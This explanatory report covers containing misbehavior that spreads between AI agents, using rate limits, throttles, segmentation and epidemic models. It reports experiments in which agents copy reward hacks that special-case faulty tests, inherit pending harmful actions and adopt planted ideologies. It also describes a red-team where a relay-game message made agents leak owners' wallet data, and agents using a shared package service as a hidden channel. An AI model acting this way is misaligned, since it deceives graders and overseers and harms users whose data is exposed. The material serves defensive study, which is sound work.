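# Limiting and cutting communication between AI agents to contain spreading misbehavior

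## How misbehavior passes from one AI agent to another

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a code editor, a web browser or a file system, to pursue a task over many steps. Companies increasingly run agents in groups. A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs, often copies of one model. Agents in a fleet divide work by reading one another's messages, files and code, and misbehavior can spread from one agent to many in the same way. Limits on communication between agents are controls that slow or cut these connections, so that misbehavior stays in one agent or spreads slowly enough for people to step in. Engineers first built several of these controls to fight computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

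Much of the evidence on agents concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Other experiments concern leaked data, false rumors and harmful commands. The following terms apply to all of these cases. An affected agent is one that shows the misbehavior and can pass it on. A seed is an affected agent that started the misbehavior without copying another agent. An exposure is a single instance of an unaffected agent reading material that carries the misbehavior, and the adoption rate is the share of exposures after which the reader adopts the misbehavior.

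### Planned and unplanned channels

A channel is any path by which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Operators build most channels on purpose, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the usual designs. Often a lead agent hands out subtasks to other agents and collects their results. In a message bus, agents publish events and a router delivers each event to the agents that subscribe to its topic. For example, one agent might sort incoming security alerts, and the router would send those about stolen passwords to an agent that analyzes accounts. With shared state, agents exchange information without an intermediary by reading from and writing to a common database, folder or document, so an agent studying industry reports can immediately see what another finds in the academic literature.

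These designs differ in how far one bad message travels. A direct message exposes its recipient, while a bad entry in a shared record exposes every agent that later opens the record, even agents that start work days later. Content also changes as agents forward, summarize and store what they receive. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason a local failure can become a failure of the whole system.

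Memory files can also carry misbehavior from one conversation to a later one. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six coding agents in a shared workspace, where they could message each other, edit common files and keep a memory file. One agent's standing instructions gave it an ideology to spread, such as whale conservation or the supremacy of AI over humans. That agent could only send direct messages. In the runs where the idea spread, the other agents took it up, discussed it among themselves and wrote it into their memory files, where it could remain after the conversation was wiped.

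Shared tools also pass material between agents whenever a tool stores what one agent puts in and returns it to the next. Some of these paths are unplanned channels, which nobody built for communication. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for them in 14 public setups for testing agents, most of which run many supposedly separate tasks side by side. In one, the software placed each task in its own container, a sealed-off working environment, but attached all the containers to the same default network. The researchers started a small service in one container and, from another, read three newly made markers through it. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer. Elsewhere they found web applications with shared accounts, and a scoring folder in which one attempt could overwrite the results of another. These checks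 tested only the infrastructure and involved no AI model. But agents have also found such paths by themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in 2026, agents meant to work in isolation used a shared package service as a message board.

### One cheat, step by step

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on copying. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. That total counts an agent once for each round it works, and about 80 percent of it comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and predictions before running it.

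Each agent receives a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so a correct program always fails that test. The instructions forbid special treatment of test inputs. If the task cannot be done as specified, they tell the agent to write ABORT and explain why. Suppose one agent, the seed, writes code that recognizes the input of the faulty test and returns the wrong answer that the test expects. All the visible tests pass, and an automatic check labels the submission accepted.

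At the end of the round, the software copies the submission and its label into a record that every teammate can open. A teammate that reads the submission is exposed to a working way past a test that no honest program can pass, and to a label showing that the system accepted it. If that teammate then cheats too, its submission also enters the record, and readers in the next round find two accepted cheats instead of one. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a filter that searched for copied text would probably have missed the spread.

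The main results are as follows.

| Experiment | Model | Share cheating without exposure | Share cheating with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: live teams with a shared record | gpt-5.6-luna | 4% (only honest work in the record) | 94% (an accepted cheat in the record) |
| 16: record planted by the experimenter | gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% (one accepted cheat) |
| 16 | gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| 16 | gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
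| 15: record planted by the experimenter | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% (an accepted cheat) |
| 12: an AI reviewer labels each submission | gpt-5.6-luna | – | 34% (a cheat that the reviewer rejected in all but one case) |
| 14: networks of 256 agents | gpt-5.6-luna | 2% (no cheating neighbor) | 44% (at least one cheating neighbor) |

The gap between 94 and 4 percent probably overstates the effect of exposure. In Experiment 2, live teammates produced the record, so the agents that saw an accepted cheat were usually also working on problems where cheating was easy. The effect was still very large in Experiment 16, where Vaid himself set the number of cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the same model's cheating rate by 52 percentage points and that of the older gpt-4.1 by 77.

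Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In Experiment 12, an AI reviewer, also running on gpt-5.6-luna, read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid offers two explanations for copying, and both seem to contribute. One is that agents treat an acceptance label as permission. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance (Experiment 9, gpt-5.6-luna). The other is that the record shows agents how to cheat, and a rejected cheat shows this as well as an accepted one. Vaid leaves it to future work to test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

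The experiment closest to a large fleet is Vaid's, which used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, unlabeled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. On one programming problem, where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the agents that weren't planted rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, with or without a planted cheater.

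Cheating carried over from one problem to the next mostly through an agent's running conversation, and little of it passed through notes. In Experiment 7, agents went on to a second problem with a blank record. Of those that could see an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with a blank record. When a fresh agent took on the second problem with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent (Experiment 11). The channels between agents also carry warnings, which can reduce cheating. With one cheater in an unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings (Experiment 10). A warning had much less effect when it arrived after the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent still cheated (Experiment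 8). All four experiments used gpt-5.6-luna.

### How much adoption varies

In all 84 of Vaid's test cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. This does not support a ranking of companies, because another Claude model cheated often in a different study. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated on coding tasks, then showed their code to untrained agents as reference material for other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52 percent of its submissions after seeing three such references and in 85 percent after seeing ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1 percent.

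Copying also depended on the form of the cheat. Those high rates came from a configuration file that altered test reports. When the reference code instead ended the test program early with a success signal, Opus 4.7 copied it less than a fifth of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looks like an ordinary part of testing, while the early exit looks unrelated to the problem. GPT-5.5 was also less resistant than it appeared from its first attempts. In runs where its first program failed and the evaluator sent back the error report, it then cheated in 15 to 25 percent of cases, depending on how many references it had seen. A fleet's adoption rate therefore varies with the model, the task, the form of the cheat and repeated failure, so an operator can't determine it from one benchmark.

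An agent can pass a cheat to another agent through a written plan alone. When the cheating models wrote plans for other agents to carry out, some of those agents implemented the cheat from the description. Agents almost never cheated when their plans came from models that did not cheat.

Wu and colleagues found a similar gap for plainly harmful actions. They gave agents 20 scenarios, such as a software release and a cloud recovery, and recorded whether each agent carried out a forbidden step. On normal tasks, the four models in the main comparison did so 0 to 5 percent of the time. When the agent inherited half-finished work with the harmful step already pending, and was told only to continue, the rate was 40 to 95 percent. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the agent received the same harmful request directly. The samples are small, with one run per scenario and condition,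 and a model with weakened refusals wrote the inherited work. Still, the experiment shows that an agent may readily continue a harmful act even if it almost never starts one.

Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the threat real but currently limited. They found that harmful ideologies spread less well than harmless ones, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt AI supremacy at all, though Gemini 3 Flash did. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions gave nearly total immunity, which fits Vaid's result on timing, since the warning is in place before any exposure.

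### A test on a live platform

Most of these experiments used small, purpose-built settings. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on a working internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, woke every few minutes, and had been interacting for weeks. They could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and vote on each other's contributions.

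In one test, the attacker sent one agent a single message disguised as a relay game. The agent was told to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and pass the instructions on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each gave up private data and picked the next target itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls at the owners' expense. It stopped only when the agents reached their caps on actions, after all six owners' data had been exposed. The platform's 30-minute delay between posts evidently did not slow direct messages.

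A rumor spread further. The attacker got one well-regarded agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which made up their own evidence. One agent that objected to the thread received more downvotes than upvotes.

In a third attack, an agent rewrote the attacker's request in its own words before passing it on, which hid the attacker's role after one step. Anyone tracing the attack back from the victim would have found only a friendly agent. Defenses spread by the same routes. One agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the platform, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research recommends limiting message rates and the number of times a message can pass between agents, quarantining suspected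 outbreaks, and adding friction to slow viral content. It did not measure how well any of these would have worked. An attacker deliberately started each of these attacks, so they are evidence of how far misbehavior spreads once it starts, but not of how often it starts.

### Spread and common cause

Many agents can misbehave at once without copying one another, because a shared trigger, such as a broken task or a flaw in the model, can affect them all. Fleets are prone to this because their members are so alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started together on the same project independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another of its experiments, agents had to share a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests.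 In one run they sent 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117. Cutting communication could not have helped there. Anthropic proposes more communication, through a central forum where agents can agree on rules.

In Vaid's experiments, some agents copied cheating from others and some cheated independently. In the first round of Experiment 2, 133 of 408 agents cheated while the shared record was still empty, so they had nothing to copy. In Experiment 3, Vaid traced most of this cheating to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents working in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. Removing the shared record would have prevented the copying in later rounds but not the first 133 cases of cheating. Repairing the test or deleting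 the sentence would have addressed those.

Some cases fall between the two. In Experiment 13, 2 of 314 agents cheated on a problem with an empty record, but 14 percent did after seeing six honest teammates fail. These agents had seen no cheating to copy, but contact still mattered because they learned from the failures that honest work would not pass.

Spreading misbehavior is harder to distinguish from a shared trigger in a live fleet, because nobody assigns exposures at random. Wu and colleagues note that agents converging on one of the OpenAI message boards may have learned of it through a hidden channel, received the same hint in their tasks or found it independently, and that the convergence alone doesn't show which. The best evidence probably comes from agents with no path to the rest. If they misbehave at the same rate as connected agents, the operator should look for a shared trigger.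 If they don't misbehave but connected agents on the same task do, the behavior is spreading, and limiting communication can help contain it.

### Where each control acts

For misbehavior to spread, a seed must appear, a channel must carry its output, another agent must read that output and adopt the behavior, and the newly affected agent must pass it on. The controls on communication act on different parts of this chain:

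- A message budget caps how much an agent may send, per unit of time or in total, which limits how many exposures one affected agent can cause.
- A virus throttle delays contact with new recipients and leaves contact with recent ones free, so it slows an affected agent's first contact with agents it has not yet exposed.
- Segmentation divides a fleet into groups whose members cannot freely reach other groups, which restricts the set of agents that a seed can expose.
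- A circuit breaker is a switch that stops calls to a tool once a measured signal crosses a threshold, then tests whether to resume, and it acts on shared tools and records where one entry can reach many readers.
- Quarantine cuts a suspected agent's channels while someone examines it, which shortens the time during which an affected agent can expose others.

Operators usually enforce limits on messages at a gateway, a service that messages normally pass through, but messages sent over an unplanned channel bypass it. These controls change the number and timing of exposures, which together with the adoption rate determine the reproduction number (R), the average number of agents to which one affected agent spreads the misbehavior while few others are affected. The controls don't make seeds rarer or agents less likely to adopt what they read, which is the role of better training, sound grading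 and early warnings.

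## When slower communication stops spread and when it only delays it

A limit on communication stops misbehavior from spreading if it brings the reproduction number, R, below 1. If R stays above 1, the limit only slows the spread. R is the product of three quantities:

R = new exposures per hour × adoption rate × hours an agent stays affected

Suppose one affected agent causes 20 new exposures an hour, one exposure in ten leads to adoption, and an agent stays affected for 2 hours. R is then 20 × 0.1 × 2 = 4, so each affected agent affects four others on average. If a limit cuts exposures to 8 an hour, R falls to 1.6. At 4 an hour, R is 0.8, so each affected agent affects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

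Because the three quantities multiply, halving any one of them halves R. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade on financial markets, reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model in which limiting how many agents a message reaches and making the agents harder to persuade trade off one for one. Spread is hard to stop on a forum that every agent reads. In a fleet of 101 agents, one post causes 100 exposures, so R stays below 1 only if fewer than 1 percent of them lead to adoption.

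Experiments have often found much higher adoption rates. Vaid measured 94 percent among agents that saw an accepted cheat. At that rate, an agent that stays affected for two hours could cause only about one new exposure in that time before R passed 1. Few teams could work under such a limit, so where adoption is high, operators also have to reduce it or shorten the time agents stay affected.

### How fast an outbreak grows

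R measures how much misbehavior multiplies from one generation of affected agents to the next, but R alone doesn't show how fast it spreads. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains that the time from one case to the cases it causes links R to speed.

In the simplest model, an affected agent causes exposures at a steady pace and is equally likely to stop at any moment. In the example above, each affected agent produces 20 × 0.1 = 2 new ones an hour. Agents stay affected for 2 hours on average, so they stop at a rate of 0.5 an hour. The net growth rate is 1.5 an hour, or (R − 1) ÷ hours affected. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a general formula, of which this is the simplest case. After t hours, one affected agent has become e^(1.5t) affected agents on average. The table shows this model's results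 for the three levels of exposure.

| New exposures per hour | R | Growth rate per hour | Time for 1 affected agent to become 100 | Affected agents after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.1 hours | 403 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 15.4 hours | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | never | 0.7 |

Cutting exposures by 60 percent makes growth five times slower, because its speed depends on how far R is above 1, and that gap shrinks from 3 to 0.6. A small further cut to 6 exposures an hour has a large effect, lowering R to 1.2 and extending the time to reach 100 affected agents to 46 hours.

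The times also depend on when agents pass the misbehavior on. Suppose teammates read one another's work only at the end of each two-hour round, so every affected agent passes the misbehavior on exactly two hours after adopting it. For fixed intervals like this, *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of mosquito-borne viruses, gives the relation R = e^(rT), where r is the growth rate and T is the interval. If R is 4, the misbehavior then takes 6.6 hours to reach 100 agents instead of 3.1. The threshold for growth is R = 1 in both cases, so an operator can more reliably predict whether an outbreak will grow than how quickly it will.

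### What a delay is worth

Suppose responders need 4 hours to find the cause and shut down the affected agents. By then, about 400 agents are affected if there is no limit, but only three or four if exposures are held to 8 an hour. The outbreak still spreads under the limit, but the cleanup is small rather than fleet-wide.

This calculation measures time from the first affected agent, but in practice the response can't start until somebody notices the outbreak. If an alarm sounds at 10 affected agents, it sounds after 1.5 hours without the limit and after 7.7 hours with it. Four hours after the alarm, about 4,000 agents are affected without the limit, if the fleet is that large, and 33 with it. The delay helps little if nobody is watching, because at 8 exposures an hour the outbreak still passes 400 affected agents after 20 hours.

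A limit that leaves R above 1 also makes it more likely that an outbreak ends by chance because the first few affected agents don't pass the misbehavior on. In the simple model, the probability of this is 1/R if the outbreak starts with one agent, so it rises from 25 percent at R = 4 to about 63 percent at R = 1.6. The limit can also reduce how many agents a surviving outbreak reaches. In the standard epidemic model, if agents mix freely and never take up the same misbehavior twice, a surviving outbreak eventually reaches about 98 percent of a large fleet at R = 4 and 64 percent at R = 1.6.

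The early-growth formula overstates spread once unaffected agents become scarce, because more and more messages go to agents that are already affected or have already read and rejected the material. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this slowdown in an experiment. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could affect one another only through documents that people shared. An attack text told an assistant to remember a certain goal and to write it, along with the instructions for spreading it, into later documents.

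In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, each assistant affected early on went on to affect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average, R, fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out. The number of affected assistants grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially, by about one every two time steps. Smaller runs show that limited exposure held back the spread. Only 18 to 55 percent of the documents that unaffected assistants read carried the attack, but once an assistant read one that did, it adopted the attack's goal in 69 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

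Agents also differ widely in how many others they affect, which an average R doesn't show. In the 30-assistant runs, 53 percent of affected assistants affected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69 percent of all transmissions. One document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps. The "hours an agent stays affected" must therefore be counted until nobody can read the agent's material any more, which may be long after the agent has stopped misbehaving.

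### Limits per link and limits per sender

An operator can cap the traffic on each link between two agents, or cap the total traffic each agent sends across all its links. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) proves that, in a mathematical model, the two limits behave differently as a network becomes denser.

Their model follows one false claim through a network. An agent has either not met the claim, received it, begun to assert it, or corrected it. For every pair of agents, the model multiplies four quantities:

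- the chance that the receiver does not already hold a correction
- the chance that it adopts the claim instead of rejecting it
- the rate at which the sender exposes it
- the average time before the sender corrects itself

The result is the expected number of adoptions this sender causes in this receiver. R is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers. Once the spread settles into a steady pattern, the number of affected agents is multiplied by R in each generation. By the first theorem, a small outbreak shrinks if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1.

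Suppose that every link carries the same exposure, τ, while an agent stays affected. If every agent has k links and adopts the claim with probability q, then R = q × τ × k. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, R is 0.64 at 16 links per agent, 1 at 25 links and 1.2 at 30. If agents have different numbers of links, a measure of connectedness that is at least the average number of links replaces k. Adding a link to any connected network raises this measure and therefore raises R. Removing links can also do harm, because agents need a minimum number of them to check one another's answers.

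The third theorem covers a fixed budget per sender. Each affected agent can cause b exposures in total and divides them evenly among its recipients. An agent with k recipients gives each one b/k exposures and causes k × q × b/k = q × b adoptions, so R = q × b however dense the network is. This also holds in networks with uneven or one-way links, provided that every agent has at least one recipient and all agents are equally likely to adopt.

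This is a strong argument for limits per sender, because they can hold R below 1 even if nobody knows exactly how the agents are connected. But the theorem's budget counts exposures, and most message limits count messages, so a forum post that 50 agents read would have to use up 50 units. The budget also covers the whole time an agent stays affected, so an hourly cap keeps R below 1 only if something also limits how many hours that lasts.

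Niu and colleagues then simulated their model 21,000 times with 32 agents, 500 times for each combination of settings. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents came to assert the false claim.

| Type of limit | Chance of adoption (q) | Links per agent | R | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exposure per link | 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| Fixed exposure per link | 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
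| Fixed exposure per link | 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| Fixed exposure per link | 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |
| Fixed budget per sender | 2/3 | 8 to 30 | 1.20 | 15.8% to 28.2% |

In a fleet this small, R = 1 is not a sharp boundary. Almost 5 percent of runs at R = 0.64 became outbreaks, and about 80 percent of runs at R = 1.2 did not. The last row shows a limit of the third theorem. With a fixed budget per sender, R was the same at every density, but the share of runs with an outbreak still varied with the number of links. The theorem describes how an outbreak starts, but the network's layout also affects how far it spreads.

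Niu and colleagues also tested six agents, all copies of the model grok-4.3. They planted a false answer in one agent and connected the six in a ring with two neighbors each, in a denser network with four neighbors each, or with every agent linked to all the others. Over 36 invented two-choice tasks, an average of 0.67 neighbors adopted the false answer in the ring, 1.33 in the denser network and 1.67 when all were connected. One exposed neighbor in three adopted it in every layout, so the increase came entirely from exposing more neighbors.

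The experiment's design fixed that adoption rate, so it doesn't measure how easily grok-4.3 picks up errors. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and every false report from another agent had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the more reliable source, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. The adoption rate was one in three because only two of the six agents had a private source with a reliability below 0.80.

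In the 12 tasks that ran until the spread ended, the false answer reached 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent in both denser networks. Spread leveled off because, with four neighbors per agent, the answer had already reached every agent that could adopt it, so adding more links did not increase it. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of exposures, but an operator would still have to measure adoption separately.

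### Growth and recovery rates in agent teams

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, estimated such rates from the behavior of agent teams. The two main parameters of their model are β, the chance that an agent adopts an error in one round from one affected agent whose output it reads, and δ, the chance that an affected agent drops the error in one round. The affected share initially grows if β × ρ is larger than δ, where ρ is the same measure of connectedness that Niu and colleagues use.

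To fit the model, they planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and recorded which agents' output contained it in each of five rounds. They ran 20 trials with each team structure.

| Team structure | β | δ | Share affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| All connected to all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

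Agents rarely recovered. Even at the highest recovery rate, 0.025, an agent would keep repeating the codeword for 40 rounds on average. Xie and colleagues found much the same in logs of attacks on six common frameworks for building agent teams. The attacks disguised false claims as company policy or urgent security fixes. The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.02, while β ranged from 0.22 to 0.99.

If agents rarely recover on their own, they stay affected until the job ends or somebody removes them. In a long job, R can then exceed 1 even at a low message rate, and an hourly limit only delays the spread. A cap on the total number of messages an agent may send would still work, because it does not depend on time. Regularly resetting agents would also work, provided the reset clears the memory and files that carry the misbehavior.

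These estimates of recovery are weak evidence, though. The codeword trials lasted five rounds, which is too short to measure a process that takes 40. Once every agent in a trial was affected, Xie and colleagues also counted all of them as affected for the remaining rounds, which lowers the estimated recovery rate. Each fit adjusts two parameters to match only four points on an average curve, so a close match is not surprising. Agents also have no reason to reject a harmless codeword, but they may have reason to reject a cheat or a false claim.

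The growth condition also fails for one of the four structures, the one-way chain. There, ρ is zero because no path leads back to an earlier agent, so the condition predicts no growth at any adoption rate, but the codeword reached 92 percent of the chain. R describes repeated multiplication, and an error can pass from the first agent to the last in a short pipeline without it. Xie and colleagues call their version of R a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

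They also fitted the model to teams protected by a filter, which splits each message into single claims and sends back those that contradict confirmed facts. In a team with a hub, the filter's fastest setting reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of affected agents at the end fell from 80 to 18 percent. However, β × ρ − δ only fell from 0.65 to 0.12, which means a small outbreak would still grow by an estimated 12 percent per step. The filter slowed the spread enough to keep it small until the run ended, but a much longer run could have given it time to grow. The strictest setting left 4 percent of agents affected, but the fitted growth was still slightly above zero.

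### The floor set by independent seeds

R only describes what happens after a first agent misbehaves, so Wu and colleagues' model has a separate term for seeds, the cases where an agent starts misbehaving by itself. If this happens with probability p at each decision, the chance of at least one seed in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p at 1 in 10,000, a fleet that makes 50,000 decisions a day has a 99 percent chance of at least one seed each day and averages five.

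When R is below 1, each seed starts a chain that eventually dies out. The seed affects R others on average, they affect R² more, and so on. The average total, including the seed, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R). With 10 seeds a day and the same adoption rate and affected time as in the first example, the daily totals are as follows.

| New exposures per hour | R | Affected agents per day |
|---|---|---|
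| 4 | 0.8 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

No limit on communication can reduce the 10 seeds. Each further reduction in exposures also protects fewer agents. Cutting exposures from 4 an hour to 2 protects 33 agents a day, while cutting them from 1 to none protects two or three and ends all communication. The number of seeds can also jump, since a common cause such as a broken task may produce many at once. If 50 appear together, about 250 agents become affected before the outbreak dies out, even at R = 0.8.

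When R is above 1, new seeds also shorten the delay that a limit provides. At R = 1.6, spread from one seed takes 15.4 hours to reach 100 affected agents, or 10.6 hours if another seed appears every hour. At R = 4, the same seeds make little difference because copying is already fast.

Human diseases follow the same pattern. In a US measles outbreak that began in the Disney theme parks, 40 early cases led to 91 more. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* estimated R at 0.69, and 40 ÷ (1 − 0.69) gives 129 total cases, close to the actual 131. That estimate comes from the same outbreak, so the match illustrates the formula but does not test it. In Los Angeles, mpox persisted at a low level even though R was probably below 1. *Viral introductions and return to baseline sexual behaviors maintain low-level mpox incidence* concludes that introductions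 from outside contributed more to weekly case numbers than earlier local spread did.

Epidemiologists also use the formula in reverse, to estimate R from the share of cases that were imported. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* found that 21 percent of cases came from abroad and put R at 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. After an incident, an operator could do the same with the share of affected agents that were seeds, meaning they had never been exposed to the misbehavior in other agents. If 10 of 50 were seeds, R was about 0.8. This works only while R is below 1, and only if the operator can tell seeds from agents that copied the misbehavior. An agent that copied it over an unplanned channel looks like a seed, which makes the estimate of R too low.

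The rate at which real agents misbehave even without communication depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 1,260 agents in 420 teams coding tasks that no honest program could pass, and told them that three earlier attempts had failed. A scripted teammate then either stayed silent, admitted to cheating or said that it had reported the problem honestly. With a silent teammate, 62.9 percent of agents cheated. After an admission of cheating, 66.2 percent did, so blocking that message would have prevented only about one in twenty cases of cheating. After the honest message, 55.7 percent cheated, and blocking the chat completely would have removed this benefit too.

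These averages combine seven models that behaved very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78.3 percent of cases with a silent teammate and in 98.3 percent after the admission, so a block could have prevented some of its cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time and never opened the chat. In 86 percent of its attempts, it had written the wrong answer that the test expected into its code before the teammate posted anything. Two Claude models never cheated, although more than 90 percent of their agents read the message. Ozer and colleagues worded the admission as a short chat message and gave each agent a different task, so no agent could copy working code. In Vaid's large networks, agents could see such code, and those with a cheating neighbor cheated far more often than the rest, so limiting communication could have prevented much more cheating there.

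An operator therefore needs to know its fleet's seed rate, and a small test cannot provide it. Wu and colleagues calculate that if none of 20 runs shows any harm, the true rate could still be as high as 13.9 percent. A fleet that handles 10,000 tasks a day would produce 10 seeds a day even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and finding a rate that low takes thousands of test runs on ordinary work.

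## Rate limits on messages and the virus throttle

The most direct way to reduce exposures is to limit how many messages an agent can send. An ordinary rate limit counts every message, while the virus throttle restricts only contact with new recipients. Normal work mostly involves messaging the same few partners, but a worm has to keep finding new ones. The throttle has been tested on worms and logs of people's messages, so for now its effect on agents can only be calculated.

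### Token buckets

A common form of rate limit is the token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r new ones per minute until it is full. Each message uses one token, and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. An agent can send at most b + rt messages in any t minutes, because it starts with at most b tokens and gains at most rt more. With b = 10 and r = 1, an agent can send 10 messages at once but no more than 70 in an hour.

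The refill rate r limits exposures over hours, while the bucket size b determines how many agents a newly affected agent can reach in its first few seconds. A large bucket allows legitimate bursts of work, but it also allows bursts of misbehavior.

In *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*, Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues (2006) designed a token bucket that limits only failed connections. A computer uses a token each time it tries to connect to another computer and gets it back if the other one answers. A worm that guesses addresses mostly gets no answer, so it soon runs out of tokens. Ordinary programs fail to connect much less often. In nine days of traffic at a company with about 500 computers, 95 percent of the machines had failed connections to fewer than 20 destinations a day. Counting failed connections would be of little use with agents, because they write to colleagues that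 exist and nearly all their messages arrive.

### How the virus throttle works

At Hewlett-Packard Labs in 2002, Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses*, observed that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. An uninfected machine makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has used recently. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a program around this difference. It keeps a list of up to five recent recipients and a queue of delayed connections, and it handles each outgoing connection as follows:

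1. If the recipient is on the list, the connection goes through at once.
2. If the recipient is new and the list has a free place, the throttle adds the recipient to the list and lets the connection through.
3. If the recipient is new and the list is full, the connection joins the queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, together with any others to the same recipient. That recipient replaces the oldest one on the list.
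5. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle removes the oldest recipient, so the next new one can pass without waiting.
6. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the throttle blocks all further connections from that machine.

A machine can therefore contact its recent partners without limit, but only about one new machine a second. In the normal traffic that Twycross and Williamson observed, the queue rarely held more than a handful of connections, so they treated a long queue as a sign of a worm. The throttle doesn't need to recognize the worm's code, so it can also stop a worm nobody has seen before. Its mistakes usually do little harm, because a legitimate connection in the queue arrives a little late instead of getting lost.

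The time until shutdown follows from how fast the queue grows:

time until shutdown = queue limit ÷ (new recipients tried per second − recipients released per second)

If a worm tries 20 new addresses a second and the throttle releases one connection a second, the queue grows by 19 connections a second. It reaches 100 after about 5.3 seconds, by which time the throttle has released about five connections.

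### Tests against worms

Twycross and Williamson measured how long the throttle took to shut off an infected machine. They used a test worm with an adjustable speed and two real worms, Nimda and Slammer. Nimda spread among Windows computers in 2001, and Slammer infected an estimated 75,000 machines within half an hour in January 2003.

| Worm | New connections tried per second | Time until shutdown | Connections let out |
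|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

The throttle stopped the slowest test worm in almost exactly the time the formula predicts. It stopped the fastest worms sooner than predicted, perhaps because they send connections in bursts instead of at an even pace. For Nimda, the formula gives 0.8 seconds at 120 connections a second, about three times the measured time. Twycross and Williamson put Nimda's speed at around 200 connections a second elsewhere in the paper, which would explain part of the gap.

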